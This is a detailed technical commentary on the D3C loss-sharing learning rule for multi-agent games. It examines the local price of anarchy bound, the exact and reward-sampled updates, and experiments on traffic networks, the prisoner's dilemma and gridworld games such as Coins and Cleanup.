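The local estimate is practical because an agent needs only its own mixed loss before and after a step, without knowing an equilibrium, the social optimum or the other agents' strategies. The egalitarian version of the bound lacks this advantage because it tracks the highest loss in the group and sums the squared gradients of all agents, so it does not split into separate estimates.

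### How tight the bound is

Gemp and colleagues give a linear game in which the bound is exact. The losses are

f₁ = x₁ − κx₂

f₂ = x₂ − κx₁

with κ > 1, and both agents start from the same number. Suppose κ = 2 and x₁ = x₂ = −10, so that each loss is 10. With Δt = 0.1, each agent lowers its number by 0.1, which saves it 0.1 but costs the other agent 0.2. Both losses rise to 10.1. The local price of anarchy is 20.2/20 = 1.01, and the bound without the margin is also 1.01. The two agree because the losses are linear, which makes the Taylor expansion exact, and because both agents' losses grow at the same rate.

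When losses grow at different rates, the bound can exceed 1 even if the total loss does not grow. In a zero-sum game with losses 10 + x₁x₂ and 10 − x₁x₂, the total is always 20, so both the true and the local price of anarchy are 1. But at x = (1, 2), gradient descent lowers agent 1's loss at a rate of 3 and raises agent 2's loss, which is 8 at that point, at the same rate. With Δt = 0.01, the bound is about 1.004. An agent that relies on the bound would have a reason to change its incentives, even though no change could reduce the total.

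The authors write that they "do not conjecture that this bound is at all tight in general". They suggest that second-order information, about how the slopes change, could tighten it. They also suggest approximating the game by one in which agents interact only in pairs and computing the price of anarchy of that simpler game.

### No signal at rest

The bound has a more serious weakness than looseness. It is exactly 1 at any equilibrium where every agent's gradient is zero, because no loss is changing there and the margin is also zero. In the two-agent example, this happens at (0, 0), where the true price of anarchy is 2. In Nash Paradox with κ = 0.1, it happens at an equilibrium where the agents lose more than five times as much as they need to.

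Gemp and colleagues note that agents that have converged to a social optimum have no reason to change their mixing weights. They do not mention that the same reasoning applies to agents that have converged to any other outcome, so the local estimate can detect agents moving towards a bad equilibrium but not agents already in one.

Part of the problem comes from the ReLU, which turns every fall in loss into 0. If the two agents at (0, 0) began to share their losses, they would start to cooperate and both losses would fall, but the estimate would not reflect this improvement. D3C's update rule adds a constant ε inside the ReLU so that the signal doesn't vanish when losses are flat.

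Minimising the local ratio can also leave the incentives too weak to bring the agents to the optimum. Suppose that the two agents cooperate at 0.3 and each keeps a share a of its own loss. Each loss then changes at the rate 1.6(a − 0.7), so it rises if a is above 0.7 and falls if a is below. The local ratio is therefore 1 for every a of 0.7 or below, and minimising it gives no reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.7. But at a = 0.7 the agents are at equilibrium and stay there, with a true price of anarchy of 1.16, whereas at a = 0.5 they would go on to the optimum.

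Designers using the estimate should therefore start adjusting incentives early in training, while losses are still changing. If agents have already learned to be selfish, designers would first have to disturb them, for instance by making them explore at random.

### When full sharing still ends badly

The local estimate can fail even if the agents share all their losses from the beginning. Gemp and colleagues show this with a game in which each of two agents has two actions. The total loss is −3/4 if agent 1 picks its first action and agent 2 its second, −1 if they do the reverse, and 0 otherwise. Each agent bears half of every loss, so both have the same objective.

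Let p be the probability that agent 1 picks its first action and q the probability that agent 2 does. The expected total loss is

(7/4)pq − (3/4)p − q.

Its slope with respect to p is (7/4)q − 3/4, which is negative when q is below 3/7. Agent 1 then moves towards its first action, agent 2 responds with its second, and the pair ends up at −3/4 instead of −1. Neither agent can improve on this outcome alone.

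The paper reports that gradient descent from random starting points reaches the worse outcome 3/7 of the time, or about 43%. This figure is correct if one agent adjusts fully before the other starts. If both adjust at once, they reach the worse outcome when p − q is above 1/7, which happens for 18/49 of uniformly random starts, or about 37%. Either way, the total loss falls at every small step, so the local price of anarchy is 1 throughout and gives no indication that a better outcome exists. Gemp and colleagues conclude that minimising the local ratio cannot be expected to solve two-player matrix games in general.

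The true price of anarchy is misleading for this game in the other direction. Adding 1 to each agent's loss makes the totals positive, with a social optimum of 1 and a worse outcome of 1.25. In the worst equilibrium, both agents randomise, with p = 4/7 and q = 3/7, and the total loss is about 1.57, so ρ ≈ 1.57. But learners that move at the same time reach this equilibrium only if p − q is exactly 1/7 at the start, and the slightest disturbance moves them away from it. Piliouras and colleagues found the same kind of instability in standard congestion games.

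In *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues propose an average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by how many starting points lead to it. For the matrix game with uniformly random starts, that average is 1 + 0.25 × 18/49 ≈ 1.09. Unlike the usual price of anarchy, it depends on the learning rule, so researchers can use it to compare rules. Sakos and colleagues prove that it is at most 2 for gradient descent in a class of symmetric two-player, two-action games, where the action that leads to the best outcome for both players is also the safer choice for a player unsure what the other will do.

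*Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* defines a "Price of Learning", which measures inefficiency relative to the social optimum at each moment of training, whether or not the agents have reached an equilibrium. For the two agents resting at (0, 0), it would be 2, while the local price of anarchy is 1. Calculating the Price of Learning requires knowing the social optimum, and calculating the average price of anarchy also requires running the learners from many starting points. The local estimate requires neither, so agents can use it while they learn.

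## The D3C update, with exact gradients and with reward samples

D3C (decentralised, differentiable, dynamic compromise) is a learning rule based on the local estimate. At every step, each agent changes its strategy to lower its mixed loss, and changes its row of the mixing matrix to slow the growth of that loss. Gemp and colleagues describe one version for games with known, differentiable losses and another for reinforcement learning, where agents only observe rewards.

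### The exact version

Agent i makes two updates at the same time:

xᵢ ← xᵢ − η ∂f^A_i/∂xᵢ

Aᵢ ← Aᵢ − η_A ∂/∂Aᵢ [ReLU(df^A_i/dt + ε) − ν ln Aᵢᵢ]

Aᵢ is agent i's row of A, η and η_A are step sizes, ε is a constant, and ν weights the penalty on sharing. df^A_i/dt is the rate at which agent i's mixed loss changes while all agents follow their gradients.

The first update is ordinary gradient descent. The second lowers the growth of the mixed loss rather than the loss itself, because an agent that chose its row to minimise its own mixed loss would pass all of its loss to the other agents. Growth also depends on how the other agents learn from the losses they receive, so an agent that lowers growth has a reason to pass on losses that change the others' behaviour.

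The bound on the local price of anarchy uses the largest of the agents' estimates, whereas in D3C each agent minimises only its own. Gemp and colleagues justify this by noting that the largest of several non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum. But agent i's row also affects the other agents' estimates, and the update omits those effects.

### One step with two agents

Take the two-agent prisoner's dilemma, with both agents cooperating at 0.4 and keeping 0.99 of their losses. Two slopes determine what happens next. Agent 1's mixed loss has a slope of 0.78 in its own action, so agent 1 reduces its cooperation, and by symmetry agent 2 does the same. Agent 1's mixed loss has a slope of −1.18 in agent 2's action, so it rises as agent 2 withdraws. Its rate of change is therefore

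−0.78² + 1.18 × 0.78 = 0.312.

The loss is rising, so the ReLU is active and agent 1 adjusts its row. Keeping more of its own loss would change the rate of increase in three ways. Agent 1 would descend a steeper slope, which contributes −1.25. It would bear more of the harm from agent 2's withdrawal, which contributes 0.94. Agent 2 would bear less of agent 1's loss and withdraw faster, which contributes 1.42. The sum of these contributions is the derivative, about 1.10. It is positive, so agent 1 lowers its kept share.

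For each unit of share, passing on more loss speeds up the growth of agent 2's mixed loss by 0.30 and slows the growth of agent 1's by 1.10. The growth of the group's total loss therefore slows by 0.80, so here agent 1's own estimate points in the right direction for the group too.

Gemp and colleagues update the row with entropic mirror descent, which multiplies each weight by a positive factor and rescales the row to sum to 1. With η_A = 0.1, the ratio between agent 1's two weights falls from 99:1 to about 89:1, and the share it keeps falls from 0.99 to 0.989. In the same step, with η = 0.01, its cooperation falls from 0.4 to 0.392.

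This method also explains why the kept share starts at 0.99 rather than 1. An entirely selfish agent would give every other agent a weight of 0, which multiplication cannot change. However, starting so close to 1 makes the first steps small. The same derivative would move a kept share of 0.5 about 25 times as far.

### Dropping the logarithm

The bound contains d/dt log f, which equals (df/dt)/f, the growth rate of the loss relative to its current size. Gemp and colleagues remove the division by f, as if the price of anarchy were a difference instead of a ratio.

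One reason to drop the division by the loss is that losses in reinforcement learning are often negative. Suppose each agent in the example receives a reward of 3 minus its original loss, so its new loss is −2.48. The loss still rises at a rate of 0.312, but dividing by −2.48 gives −0.126. The agent would then count as improving under the ReLU and would not change its row. Dropping the division also means that the result no longer depends on where the loss scale has its zero. With the division, adding 100 to each loss would cut the relative growth to about 0.003.

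Gemp and colleagues add that the two rules give proportional updates when losses are large, but this isn't true in general. When an agent keeps more of its loss, growth is divided by a larger number, so relative growth is lower. In the example, this effect cancels 28% of the derivative, no matter how large a constant the designer adds to the losses. The two rules still agree on the direction here, because an agent with two weights can only shift weight one way or the other.

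### What ε and the penalty do

The constant ε replaces the bound's second term, the margin that depended on the squared gradient. An agent adjusts its row unless its loss is falling at a rate above ε, so with ε = 0, any decrease is enough for it to leave the row unchanged.

In the example, whether the agents reach the optimum depends on ε. For a fixed kept share a, they move towards a cooperation level of 1 − a. While they cooperate more than this but less than one half, their losses rise and they share more, which raises 1 − a. With ε = 0, the adjustment stops as soon as 1 − a exceeds their cooperation level. If they start at 0.4 with the step sizes above, this happens after 24 steps, when each agent keeps 0.71 of its loss. The price of anarchy at that share is 1.17.

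If ε is above 0, the ReLU stays active when the agents come to rest. The derivative in an agent's own kept share is then

4a(2a − 1).

It is 3.88 at a = 0.99, 0.48 at a = 0.6 and zero at a = 0.5. Below 0.5 it is negative, so an agent that shares too much takes some of its loss back. With small steps, both agents end up keeping half of their own loss and reach the social optimum.

At rest, the signal comes from how the other agent would respond. If agent 1 passes on slightly more, agent 2 starts to cooperate more, which lowers agent 1's mixed loss. At a = 0.5, a small change in agent 2's action no longer affects agent 1's mixed loss, so agent 1 gains nothing by changing its row.

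A positive ε does not help when this response is missing. In Nash Paradox, each agent's loss has zero slope in both agents' actions at the equilibrium (0, 0). Changing the split therefore moves neither agent, and the derivative is zero for any ε.

The ReLU also prevents some mistakes. If the two agents cooperate at 0.9 and keep 0.99 of their losses, those losses are falling quickly, and more selfishness would make them fall faster. The derivative is about −6, so without the ReLU the agents would move towards complete selfishness. With the ReLU and a small ε, they do not change their rows until they have passed the optimum and their losses start to rise.

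The penalty always pushes the agents towards selfishness. When the update is at rest with ε above 0, the penalty balances the other term, so 4a²(2a − 1) = ν. Each agent then keeps 0.54 of its loss if ν = 0.1 and 0.73 if ν = 1. When ν is 4 or more, the agents share nothing. Kwon and colleagues saw this effect when they ran D3C on the same game with different values of ν. Stronger penalties brought the agents closer to (0, 0), which was worse for their average loss and for most of the group goals tested.

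### When agents adjust at different speeds

The derivatives for both rows are zero at every pair of kept shares that sum to 1, including equal shares, and all of these pairs lead to the social optimum. The agent that adjusts faster can therefore pass on more.

Suppose agent 2 never changes its row and keeps 0.99 of its loss, while agent 1 follows D3C with ε above 0. Agent 1 shares more and more of its loss until it keeps only 0.01 of it. Both agents then cooperate at one half and have an original loss of 0.5. But if the shared losses are real payments, agent 1 bears 0.01 of the total and agent 2 bears 0.99, only slightly less than the loss of 1 it would bear if both were selfish.

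D3C also has no general guarantee that the two updates converge together. For a fixed mixing matrix, Gemp and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads to a single equilibrium of the mixed game if strategies are unrestricted and each original loss curves upwards more strongly in each action alone than through the interactions between actions. The losses in the two-agent example meet this curvature condition, but those in Nash Paradox do not. The result also does not show whether an agent free to pick any other rule would still choose its row of the matrix by D3C's rule.

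### Improve-stay, suffer-shift

With ε = 0, D3C resembles win-stay, lose-shift, a strategy for repeated games in which a player repeats its last move after a good result and switches after a bad one. Gemp and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this strategy outperformed tit-for-tat (copying the opponent's last move) in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They call their own rule "Improve-Stay, Suffer-Shift".

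D3C responds to whether the loss is rising or falling, while win-stay, lose-shift compares each result with a fixed standard. When cooperation is 0.9, each selfish agent has a loss of 0.82, but the loss is falling, so under D3C the agents keep their rows. When cooperation is 0.45, the loss is only 0.505, but it is rising, so they change their rows. Win-stay, lose-shift might do the opposite in both cases.

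In the exact version of D3C, an agent also uses the derivative to choose which way to shift, whereas a player using win-stay, lose-shift has only one other move to try.

Gemp and colleagues see the resemblance as a link between a simple rule for individuals and the efficiency of the whole group. The link is loose because it depends on looking only at the next learning step, removing the logarithm and using a small ε.

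### Why agents track the mixed loss

Gemp and colleagues also tried minimising the growth of each agent's original loss, which is presumably its real objective. On the prisoner's dilemma, this worked for two players but failed to minimise the price of anarchy for 3, 5 or 10, and they dropped the approach.

The success with two players is easy to check. When the agents are at rest, the derivative of the original loss's growth with respect to an agent's own kept share, a, is 4(2a − 1), which again leads to a share of one half.

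The social optimum is no longer a fixed point when the game has more players. Each agent decides separately how much to cooperate with each of the others, and wants them to cooperate with it but not with one another. With three agents, the total loss is lowest when everyone cooperates at a level of 1/3, which happens when each agent keeps a third of its own loss.

To slow the growth of its original loss, an agent at rest shifts weight towards the agent whose actions affect that loss most, as measured by the squared slope. At the optimum, the squared slope is 0.89 for the agent's own actions and 2.22 for each other agent's, so the agent keeps passing on its loss until it retains none. Every agent then cooperates at 1/2, and the total loss is 12.5% above the optimum.

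The mixed loss avoids this problem because, when all agents share equally, each agent's mixed loss is the group average. The slopes of that average are all zero at the optimum, so no agent changes its row, regardless of the number of agents.

Overshooting cannot fully explain the reported failures. By the same calculation, the total with ten agents is only 0.1% above the optimum, so something else probably went wrong in that experiment.

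### The version for reinforcement learning

To calculate df^A_i/dt, an agent must differentiate its mixed loss with respect to every agent's strategy and know how those strategies will change. In reinforcement learning, it usually has neither the formulas nor access to the other agents' strategies. The second version of D3C therefore estimates the effect of changing the row by trying a change. Gemp and colleagues also describe this as an evolutionary strategy, a method that tests random variations and learns from the results.

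Each agent repeats the following steps:

1. It draws a random direction u, a list of n numbers with total length 1. It adds δu to the logarithms of its weights and rescales the weights to sum to 1.
2. It draws a trial length τ, a whole number of episodes from 5 to 10, and uses the perturbed row throughout the trial.
3. In each episode, it acts, broadcasts its reward and receives the rewards of the others. It trains its policy on the mixed reward, the sum of everybody's rewards weighted by the shares assigned to it.
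4. It records the mean return G over the trial.
5. At the end, it compares G with G_b, the mean return from its previous trial, and calculates s = ReLU((G_b − G)/τ + ε).
6. It goes back to its unperturbed weights and subtracts η_A s u from their logarithms. It also adds a small correction for the penalty, limits the logarithms to the range from −5 to 5, and rescales the weights. Then it starts a new trial.

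The first trial has no predecessor, so the agent compares its return with 0.

Suppose ε is 0 and an agent in a two-player game keeps 0.99 of its reward. It draws the direction (0.8, −0.6) and, with δ = 0.1, tries keeping 0.991. Its mean return falls from 12 to 9 over a trial of 6 episodes, so s = 3/6 = 0.5. The agent then moves against the perturbation and keeps slightly less than 0.99. If its return had risen, s would have been 0 and the agent would have left its row unchanged.

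One trial gives little information about the gradient, because the return may have changed for other reasons. Over many trials, directions that lead to larger losses produce larger steps in the opposite direction, so the average step approximates a gradient descent step. The standard formula for this estimate also multiplies each step by n/δ, but the algorithm omits that factor, which only changes the effective learning rate.

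The comparison assumes that the perturbation has time to influence how the other agents learn. Near the starting point, this influence is weak. With two agents and δ = 0.1, a trial changes the weight that the other agent gives to the first one's reward from 0.01 to somewhere between 0.009 and 0.012. Five to ten episodes of training on almost the same rewards will rarely change behaviour visibly. The other agent is also testing its own perturbation, which adds noise to the comparison.

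### A direct effect of the split

The exact derivative describes only how the mixed loss would change through learning under a given split, while the sampled comparison also includes the direct effect of changing the split between two trials.

Suppose two agents each earn 100 per episode and share equally. A perturbation can raise an agent's kept share to about 0.535, which raises its mixed return from 100 to 103.5 even if neither agent changes its behaviour. The opposite perturbation lowers the return to 96.5. With ε = 0, only the second perturbation leads to an update, which makes the agent keep more.

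Negative rewards reverse the bias. Keeping more of a negative reward lowers the agent's return, so the agent learns to pass more of it on. Adding a constant to every reward can therefore change what D3C learns, although Gemp and colleagues dropped the logarithm partly to avoid this kind of dependence.

### Limits on the weights

The lower limit of −5 prevents an agent from reducing another agent's weight to almost nothing, since e⁻⁵ is about 0.0067. The upper limit has practically no effect, because the logarithm of a share is never above 0.

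The lower limit matters more in larger groups. In the five-player game Cleanup, a kept share of 0.99 leaves each other agent 0.0025, which is below the limit. The first updates therefore raise these shares and lower the kept share to about 0.97, whatever the rewards are. In a group of 100, the same limit would lower the kept share to about a third. A designer who wants agents to start nearly selfish would have to reduce the limit as the group grows.

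### What agents have to communicate

In the sampled version, agents exchange rewards but not strategies, observations or neural network parameters. Each agent also needs to know the share it receives of every other agent's reward. The sender can avoid revealing its row by multiplying the reward by the share before sending it.

If every agent sends its reward to every other agent at each time step, five agents exchange 20 numbers per step and 100 agents exchange 9,900. Gemp and colleagues suggest reducing this by sending rewards to randomly chosen agents, with probabilities given by the mixing weights, or by learning rows in which most weights are zero. They leave both methods to future work.

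The agents also have to report their rewards truthfully, since the algorithm doesn't check the reports. This is easy to ensure when one designer controls all the agents, but not when they belong to competing owners.

### The published setting of ε

Gemp and colleagues list η_A = 0.001, δ = 0.1 and ε = 100 for the gridworld games Coins, Cleanup and HarvestPatch. If this value of ε is not a misprint, the agents almost always change their rows.

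The ReLU gives 0 only if the mean return rises by at least 100 per episode of the trial, or 500 to 1,000 from one trial to the next. In Coins, an episode lasts 500 steps and an agent earns 1 for each coin, so it can earn at most 500 per episode and a rise of that size is practically impossible. According to the paper's text, an agent updates only if its loss has increased, but with ε = 100 it also updates after improvements.

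The size of the steps hardly depends on the returns either. In the earlier example, the return fell from 12 to 9 and s was 0.5. With ε = 100, s is 100.5, and the ratio between the agent's two weights falls from 99 to 86.0. If the return had risen from 9 to 12, s would be 99.5 and the ratio would fall to 86.1. Whether the return rises or falls, the agent moves against the direction it has just tried, and by almost the same amount.

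In the exact version, a large ε would only keep the ReLU active, because adding a constant does not change the derivative. In the sampled version, ε multiplies the random direction. Its contribution averages to zero over many trials, so it does not bias the learning, but it adds a lot of noise. In the example, the random part of the step is 200 times as large as the part that depends on the returns.

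This noise alone can produce sharing. With two agents, each trial changes the logarithm of the ratio between the weights by about 0.1 in a random direction. After about 2,100 trials, or 16,000 episodes, the typical net change is large enough to move an agent from a kept share of 0.99 to an equal split. The agents start close to the selfish limit, so they have little room to drift except towards more sharing.

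The paper also gives inconsistent values for the penalty ν. The text sets it to 10⁻⁵ in Coins and 0 in the other games, while the table of settings lists 10⁻⁶ for all three gridworlds. Either value is too small to matter.

Trust-Your-Brother, a small game in which two agents flee from a predator, uses ε = 0, so the sampled rule does work as improve-stay, suffer-shift there. For the three gridworlds, a control run with the same random steps but no information about returns would show how much of any improvement comes from drift alone.

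## Tests in traffic, the prisoner's dilemma and gridworld games

Gemp and colleagues compare D3C with selfish learners, which train on their own rewards, and fully cooperative learners, which train on the group's average reward. The selfish learners show how bad the outcome is without sharing, and the cooperative learners show how much there is to gain. In games where the researchers cannot compute the price of anarchy, they divide D3C's total loss by that of the cooperative learners and call the result the "ratio to optimal".

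However, cooperative learners do not always reach the best outcome. In the two-action game where full sharing can end badly, they settle on the worse outcome from more than a third of random starts. In *SocialJax*'s version of Clean Up, agents whose rewards were halfway between individual and common earned more than agents with a common reward. A ratio of 1 therefore means that D3C did as well as learners with a common reward, whose result may be below the best possible.

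Garrido-Merchán points out that extra actions can lower the reward that selfish learners get at equilibrium, as the shortcut does, so a drop in the selfish baseline's performance does not necessarily mean that training failed. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires comparing the baseline with a central planner on the same problem.

A convincing test also needs many random starts, because the starting point can determine which outcome the learners reach. It needs to report each agent's result as well as the total, because the total can improve while one agent does worse.

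### Traffic

Gemp and colleagues trained the four drivers in 1,000 runs, starting from random strategies and using either gradient descent or the exact version of D3C. Without the shortcut, both methods brought the price of anarchy close to 1. With the shortcut, selfish drivers each took 80 minutes, while the average ratio of travel time to the optimum under D3C was close to 1.

The ratio can be close to 1 even when the drivers have not reached the even split. If they share moderately, two of them still take the shortcut, but the total of 270 minutes is only 4% above the optimum.

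The random starts probably helped D3C. If each driver starts by picking one of the three routes with equal probability, the expected total is 280 minutes. Selfish learning raises it to 320, and this growth in losses leads D3C to adjust the incentives. If all the drivers started on the shortcut, losses would not grow in this way.

The researchers then generated 1,000 random networks of the same shape. The two congested roads took 1 to 20 minutes per car. Each fixed road took 10 to 20 minutes longer than its competing congested road would with all four cars on it. The crossing time from A to B was chosen so that the shortcut was always each driver's fastest route, although total travel time would be lower, by a set margin, if nobody used it. On average, D3C drivers had shorter commutes than selfish drivers.

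If the margin is 8 minutes or less, the best plan in some of these networks still uses the shortcut. Suppose the congested roads take 10 minutes per car, the fixed roads 60 minutes and the crossing 2 minutes. Selfish drivers need 328 minutes in total, and closing the shortcut lowers this to 320. If two drivers take the shortcut and one takes each older route, the total is only 304. This split is an equilibrium once each driver keeps at most 0.36 of its own travel time, so loss sharing can reduce total travel time more than closing the shortcut does in this network.

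All 1,000 networks were built to have Braess's paradox, so the results are weak evidence about road networks in general, where selfish routing may already be efficient and sharing could do harm. All drivers also start from the same place. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* instead studies a Braess network with two starting points, because different groups often live in different parts of a city. In such a network, the total commute could get shorter while one group's commute gets longer.

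### The prisoner's dilemma with ten players

In the ten-player prisoner's dilemma, each player chooses nine numbers, one for how much it cooperates with each opponent. A player's loss contains a squared term for every choice in the game. The loss is lowest when the player's own choices are 0, its opponents don't cooperate with one another, and each opponent cooperates with it at a level c.

The paper gives the price of anarchy of the n-player game as n/(c(n − 1)), which would grow without limit as c approaches 0. However, its own loss function gives a different result. At equilibrium nobody cooperates, so each of the n(n − 1) choices in the game costs one player c², for a total of n(n − 1)c². The total is lowest when every choice is c/n, and it is then (n − 1)²c². Dividing the first total by the second gives

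ρ = n/(n − 1),

which does not depend on c. The paper's formula comes from writing c instead of c² in the equilibrium total. Changing c only changes the scale on which the game measures cooperation, so it cannot affect the ratio.

The correction makes one of the experiments less impressive. Gemp and colleagues tested ten players with c = 1 and c = 1/9, and they report a price of anarchy of 10/9 for the first and 10 for the second. The correct value is 10/9 for both, so selfish players lose only 11% more than they have to. The two-player version has a price of anarchy of 2, which leaves the most room for improvement.

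The exact version of D3C reached the social optimum in all three settings, over 1,000 runs each, with too little variation to be visible in the plots. With ten players and c = 1, reaching the optimum lowers each player's loss from 9 to 8.1. The gain is small, but it required 90 choices and 100 mixing weights to converge together.

### Cooperators among defectors

Gemp and colleagues also prove that in mixed groups, where some players always defect and the rest use D3C, the D3C players end up with lower losses than the defectors. The proof assumes that D3C minimises the D3C players' combined loss, which the experiments support but no theorem guarantees.

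The cooperators do well because they can choose whom to cooperate with. Helping a defector would benefit only the defector, so they cooperate only with one another. The defectors do even worse than if everybody defected, because each player in this game is harmed when others cooperate among themselves.

To see how much depends on this exclusion, suppose instead that each player has to choose one level of cooperation towards everybody. The cooperators again minimise their own subgroup's total loss. With ten players and c = 1, the losses per player are as follows:

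| Defectors | Cooperator, targeted | Defector, targeted | Cooperator, one level for all | Defector, one level for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.11 | 9.89 | 8.21 | 8.01 |
| 5 | 8.20 | 9.80 | 8.64 | 8.47 |
| 8 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 8.94 | 8.83 |

When cooperators cannot exclude anyone, defectors do better than cooperators. A single defector among nine cooperators has a loss of 8.01, compared with 8.10 if it joined them. The cooperators still do better than under universal defection, where the loss is 9, but each would do even better by leaving the scheme. The cooperators' advantage over defectors therefore comes from this particular game and not from D3C.

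Many real dilemmas resemble the second version. People who clean up a river or the air cannot easily keep the benefits from those who did nothing to help.

### Two prey and a predator

Trust-Your-Brother tests the sampled version of D3C. A predator chases two prey around a table with six positions. It moves towards the nearer prey and stops once it is next to one. A prey loses 1 for each step it ends next to the predator and 0.01 for each attempt to move. A prey directly between the predator and the other prey can escape only if the other prey moves out of the way at the same time.

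Episodes last five steps. In each batch of ten episodes, each of the two prey starts closer to the predator in five, so both need help equally often. The prey have very simple policies with two inputs and learn by REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them.

Across 1,000 runs, D3C approached the highest possible total return, and the prey gave each other's rewards more weight as they learned. This game is the clearest test of the sampled rule because ε = 0.

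The dilemma is also easy because agents need to share very little of each other's losses. Suppose one prey steps aside at a loss of 0.01, which lets the other escape for one step and lose 0.01 instead of 1. D3C usually starts with a weight of 0.99 on an agent's own loss and 0.01 on the other's. The helper therefore counts its own loss as 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 and the reduction in the other's loss as 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. These are equal, so any additional sharing makes helping worthwhile.

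### Coins

In Coins, two agents move around a five-by-five grid where coins of two types appear at random. Each type belongs to one of the agents. An agent gets a reward of 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin belongs to the other agent, the other agent loses 2. The agents' combined reward is highest when each picks up only its own coins.

Coins requires much more sharing than Trust-Your-Brother. If each agent keeps a share a of its reward and passes the rest to the other, an agent that takes the other's coin receives a − 2(1 − a). This is negative only if a is below 2/3, so each agent has to pass on more than a third of its reward before stealing reduces the thief's own reward.

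Over ten training runs, D3C's returns approached those of fully cooperative agents. Gemp and colleagues also included an algorithm from *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) that had already been tried on Coins. Its agents learn to return good or bad treatment by imitating each other, without transferring rewards.

Cooperation between D3C agents was unstable. In one run that started at a kept share of 0.9, the agents learned to cooperate, went back to taking each other's coins, and later cooperated again. Both agents gave more weight to their own rewards during the period when they stopped cooperating. Gemp and colleagues saw such oscillations under various settings. Averaging over ten runs can hide them, and a designer who stopped training at the wrong moment would be left with selfish agents.

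The researchers also measured the correlation between changes in the two agents' weights and found coefficients between 0.19 and 0.34. When they recombined the trajectories at random, the coefficients were significantly lower (p = 0.018). They describe these changes as reciprocal.

Each agent draws its random steps independently, so the changes should be uncorrelated if the agents' sharing was only random drift, as the published ε of 100 would suggest. The correlation suggests that returns influenced the weights, or that these runs used a smaller ε. It does not prove that the agents were responding to each other, because a drop in both agents' returns could have caused both changes.

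### Cleanup and HarvestPatch

In the five-player Cleanup, players earn rewards for eating apples but not for cleaning the river that the apples need, so each would rather leave the cleaning to the others. Over ten runs, players trained with D3C earned higher rewards than selfish learners, both in total and individually.

Fully cooperative learners always ended up with a fixed division of labour in which three players ate and two cleaned. D3C players took turns, and all earned something. Gemp and colleagues illustrate this with the individual returns from three randomly chosen runs.

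How much the difference matters depends on who receives the rewards. If one company owns all five robots, it may not care which of them collects the apples, but if each robot has a different owner, the owners of the two cleaners get nothing unless the others pay them.

The comparison between D3C and selfish learners was slightly uneven. Both used A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with default settings, but the researchers also tuned D3C's additional settings in five validation runs for Coins and five for Cleanup. They did not compare D3C with agents that keep a fixed, intermediate share of their rewards, a simpler method that did well in *SocialJax*. The experiment therefore does not show that learning the shares was necessary.

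In HarvestPatch, apples grow in separate patches, and a patch dies if the players eat too many of its apples, so they have to spread their harvest across patches. D3C also improved on selfish learners in this game, but the total reward rose slowly.

### Teams and unequal outcomes

The election between two parties of two candidates also tests whether D3C does something different from maximising the total, as does the game in which averaging drives one agent's loss to infinity. In the election, the candidates formed two teams. Gemp and colleagues regard agents that minimise the same loss as parts of a single agent, so by their reasoning D3C had reduced four agents to two.

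They support this with the eigenvalues of the matrix that describes how each candidate's learning responds to changes in the strategies. The imaginary part of an eigenvalue measures the circling motion typical of zero-sum contests. It was 0.21 in the trained system, compared with 0.25 for two perfect teams and 0 if everybody minimised the total loss.

The mixing weights explain the difference. They are about 0.46 each for a candidate's own loss and its colleague's, and 0.04 for each opponent's. Suppose one party's success lowers the loss of both its candidates by 1 and raises the loss of both opponents by 1. A candidate in the first party counts 0.46 + 0.46 of the gains and 0.04 + 0.04 of the losses, which leaves a stake of about 0.84. The ratio of 0.21 to 0.25 is also 0.84. D3C thus weakened the competition between the parties by about a sixth. This result comes from one simulation, and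 the researchers do not report how often teams form from other starting points.

In the other game, called Efficient but Unfair, D3C spared agent 1 the infinite loss that full cooperation causes. But compared with selfish learning, it lowered the total loss by only 0.083 and raised agent 1's loss by 1.079, or 13 times as much.

Gemp and colleagues say the game could also result from a badly specified loss. If agent 1's true loss were twice as large as the stated one, harming agent 1 would no longer lower the total. A method that stops early does less damage when the designer has made such a mistake.

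### Goals other than the total

Kwon and colleagues also ran D3C with goals other than the total loss. Over three runs in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, D3C reached the target strategies that budget-balanced mixing allows. It came fairly close to some of the other targets, but did worse the further a target was from the reachable area.

D3C ran ten times on the four-driver network for each of four goals: short commutes, equal commutes, both together, and low emissions. Each tree along a road offset one car's emissions, and there was one tree on each older route and two on the shortcut. Net emissions are therefore zero when two drivers take the shortcut and one takes each older route, and their commutes total 270 minutes. The fastest split totals 260 minutes but leaves two cars' emissions without an offset.

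Agents scored best on each goal when they had trained for it, with one exception. Agents trained for both short and equal commutes had shorter commutes than agents trained only for short ones. Kwon and colleagues think the equality term made it easier for D3C to find the best solution.

The reason may be that the 260-minute and 270-minute outcomes differ by only 10 minutes in total, which gives an agent little incentive to prefer the faster one. In the slower outcome, two drivers need 60 minutes and two need 75, while in the faster one all four need 65. Adding each driver's distance from the average to the total widens the gap from 10 minutes to 40. Equality alone would be a poor goal, since the commutes are also equal when everybody takes the shortcut and needs 80 minutes.

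They then tested D3C on a seven-player version of Cleanup, with three runs for each goal. With the original goal of maximising total reward, the D3C agents harvested poorly. Their rewards were fairly equal, as they were among selfish learners, but mostly because no agent earned much. When the goal combined total reward and equality, the D3C agents earned about as much in total as fully cooperative agents, and their rewards were much more equal.

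The poor result with the original goal is the strongest experimental evidence against D3C, because the method had worked in the five-player version. This group was larger, and the agents used a different learning algorithm, A3C. Kwon and colleagues did not test whether either difference was responsible. D3C agents start at a kept share of 0.99, while the estimated self-interest level of Melting Pot's seven-player Clean Up is only 0.25 to 0.29, so the kept share has to fall a long way.

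Kwon and colleagues also tested the trained agents with unfamiliar partners, using scenarios from Melting Pot. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes each scenario as an environment combined with a background population, a fixed set of agents that the tested agents have not met. The suite has more than 50 environments and 250 scenarios. In Clean Up, the background agents included altruists, free riders, agents that take turns, and agents that clean only if others do.

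Agents trained for total reward and equality had the highest average score. Kwon and colleagues had included agents trained in the test scenarios as an upper limit, but these specialists scored lower. Their training had therefore probably not converged, and the highest possible score is unknown.

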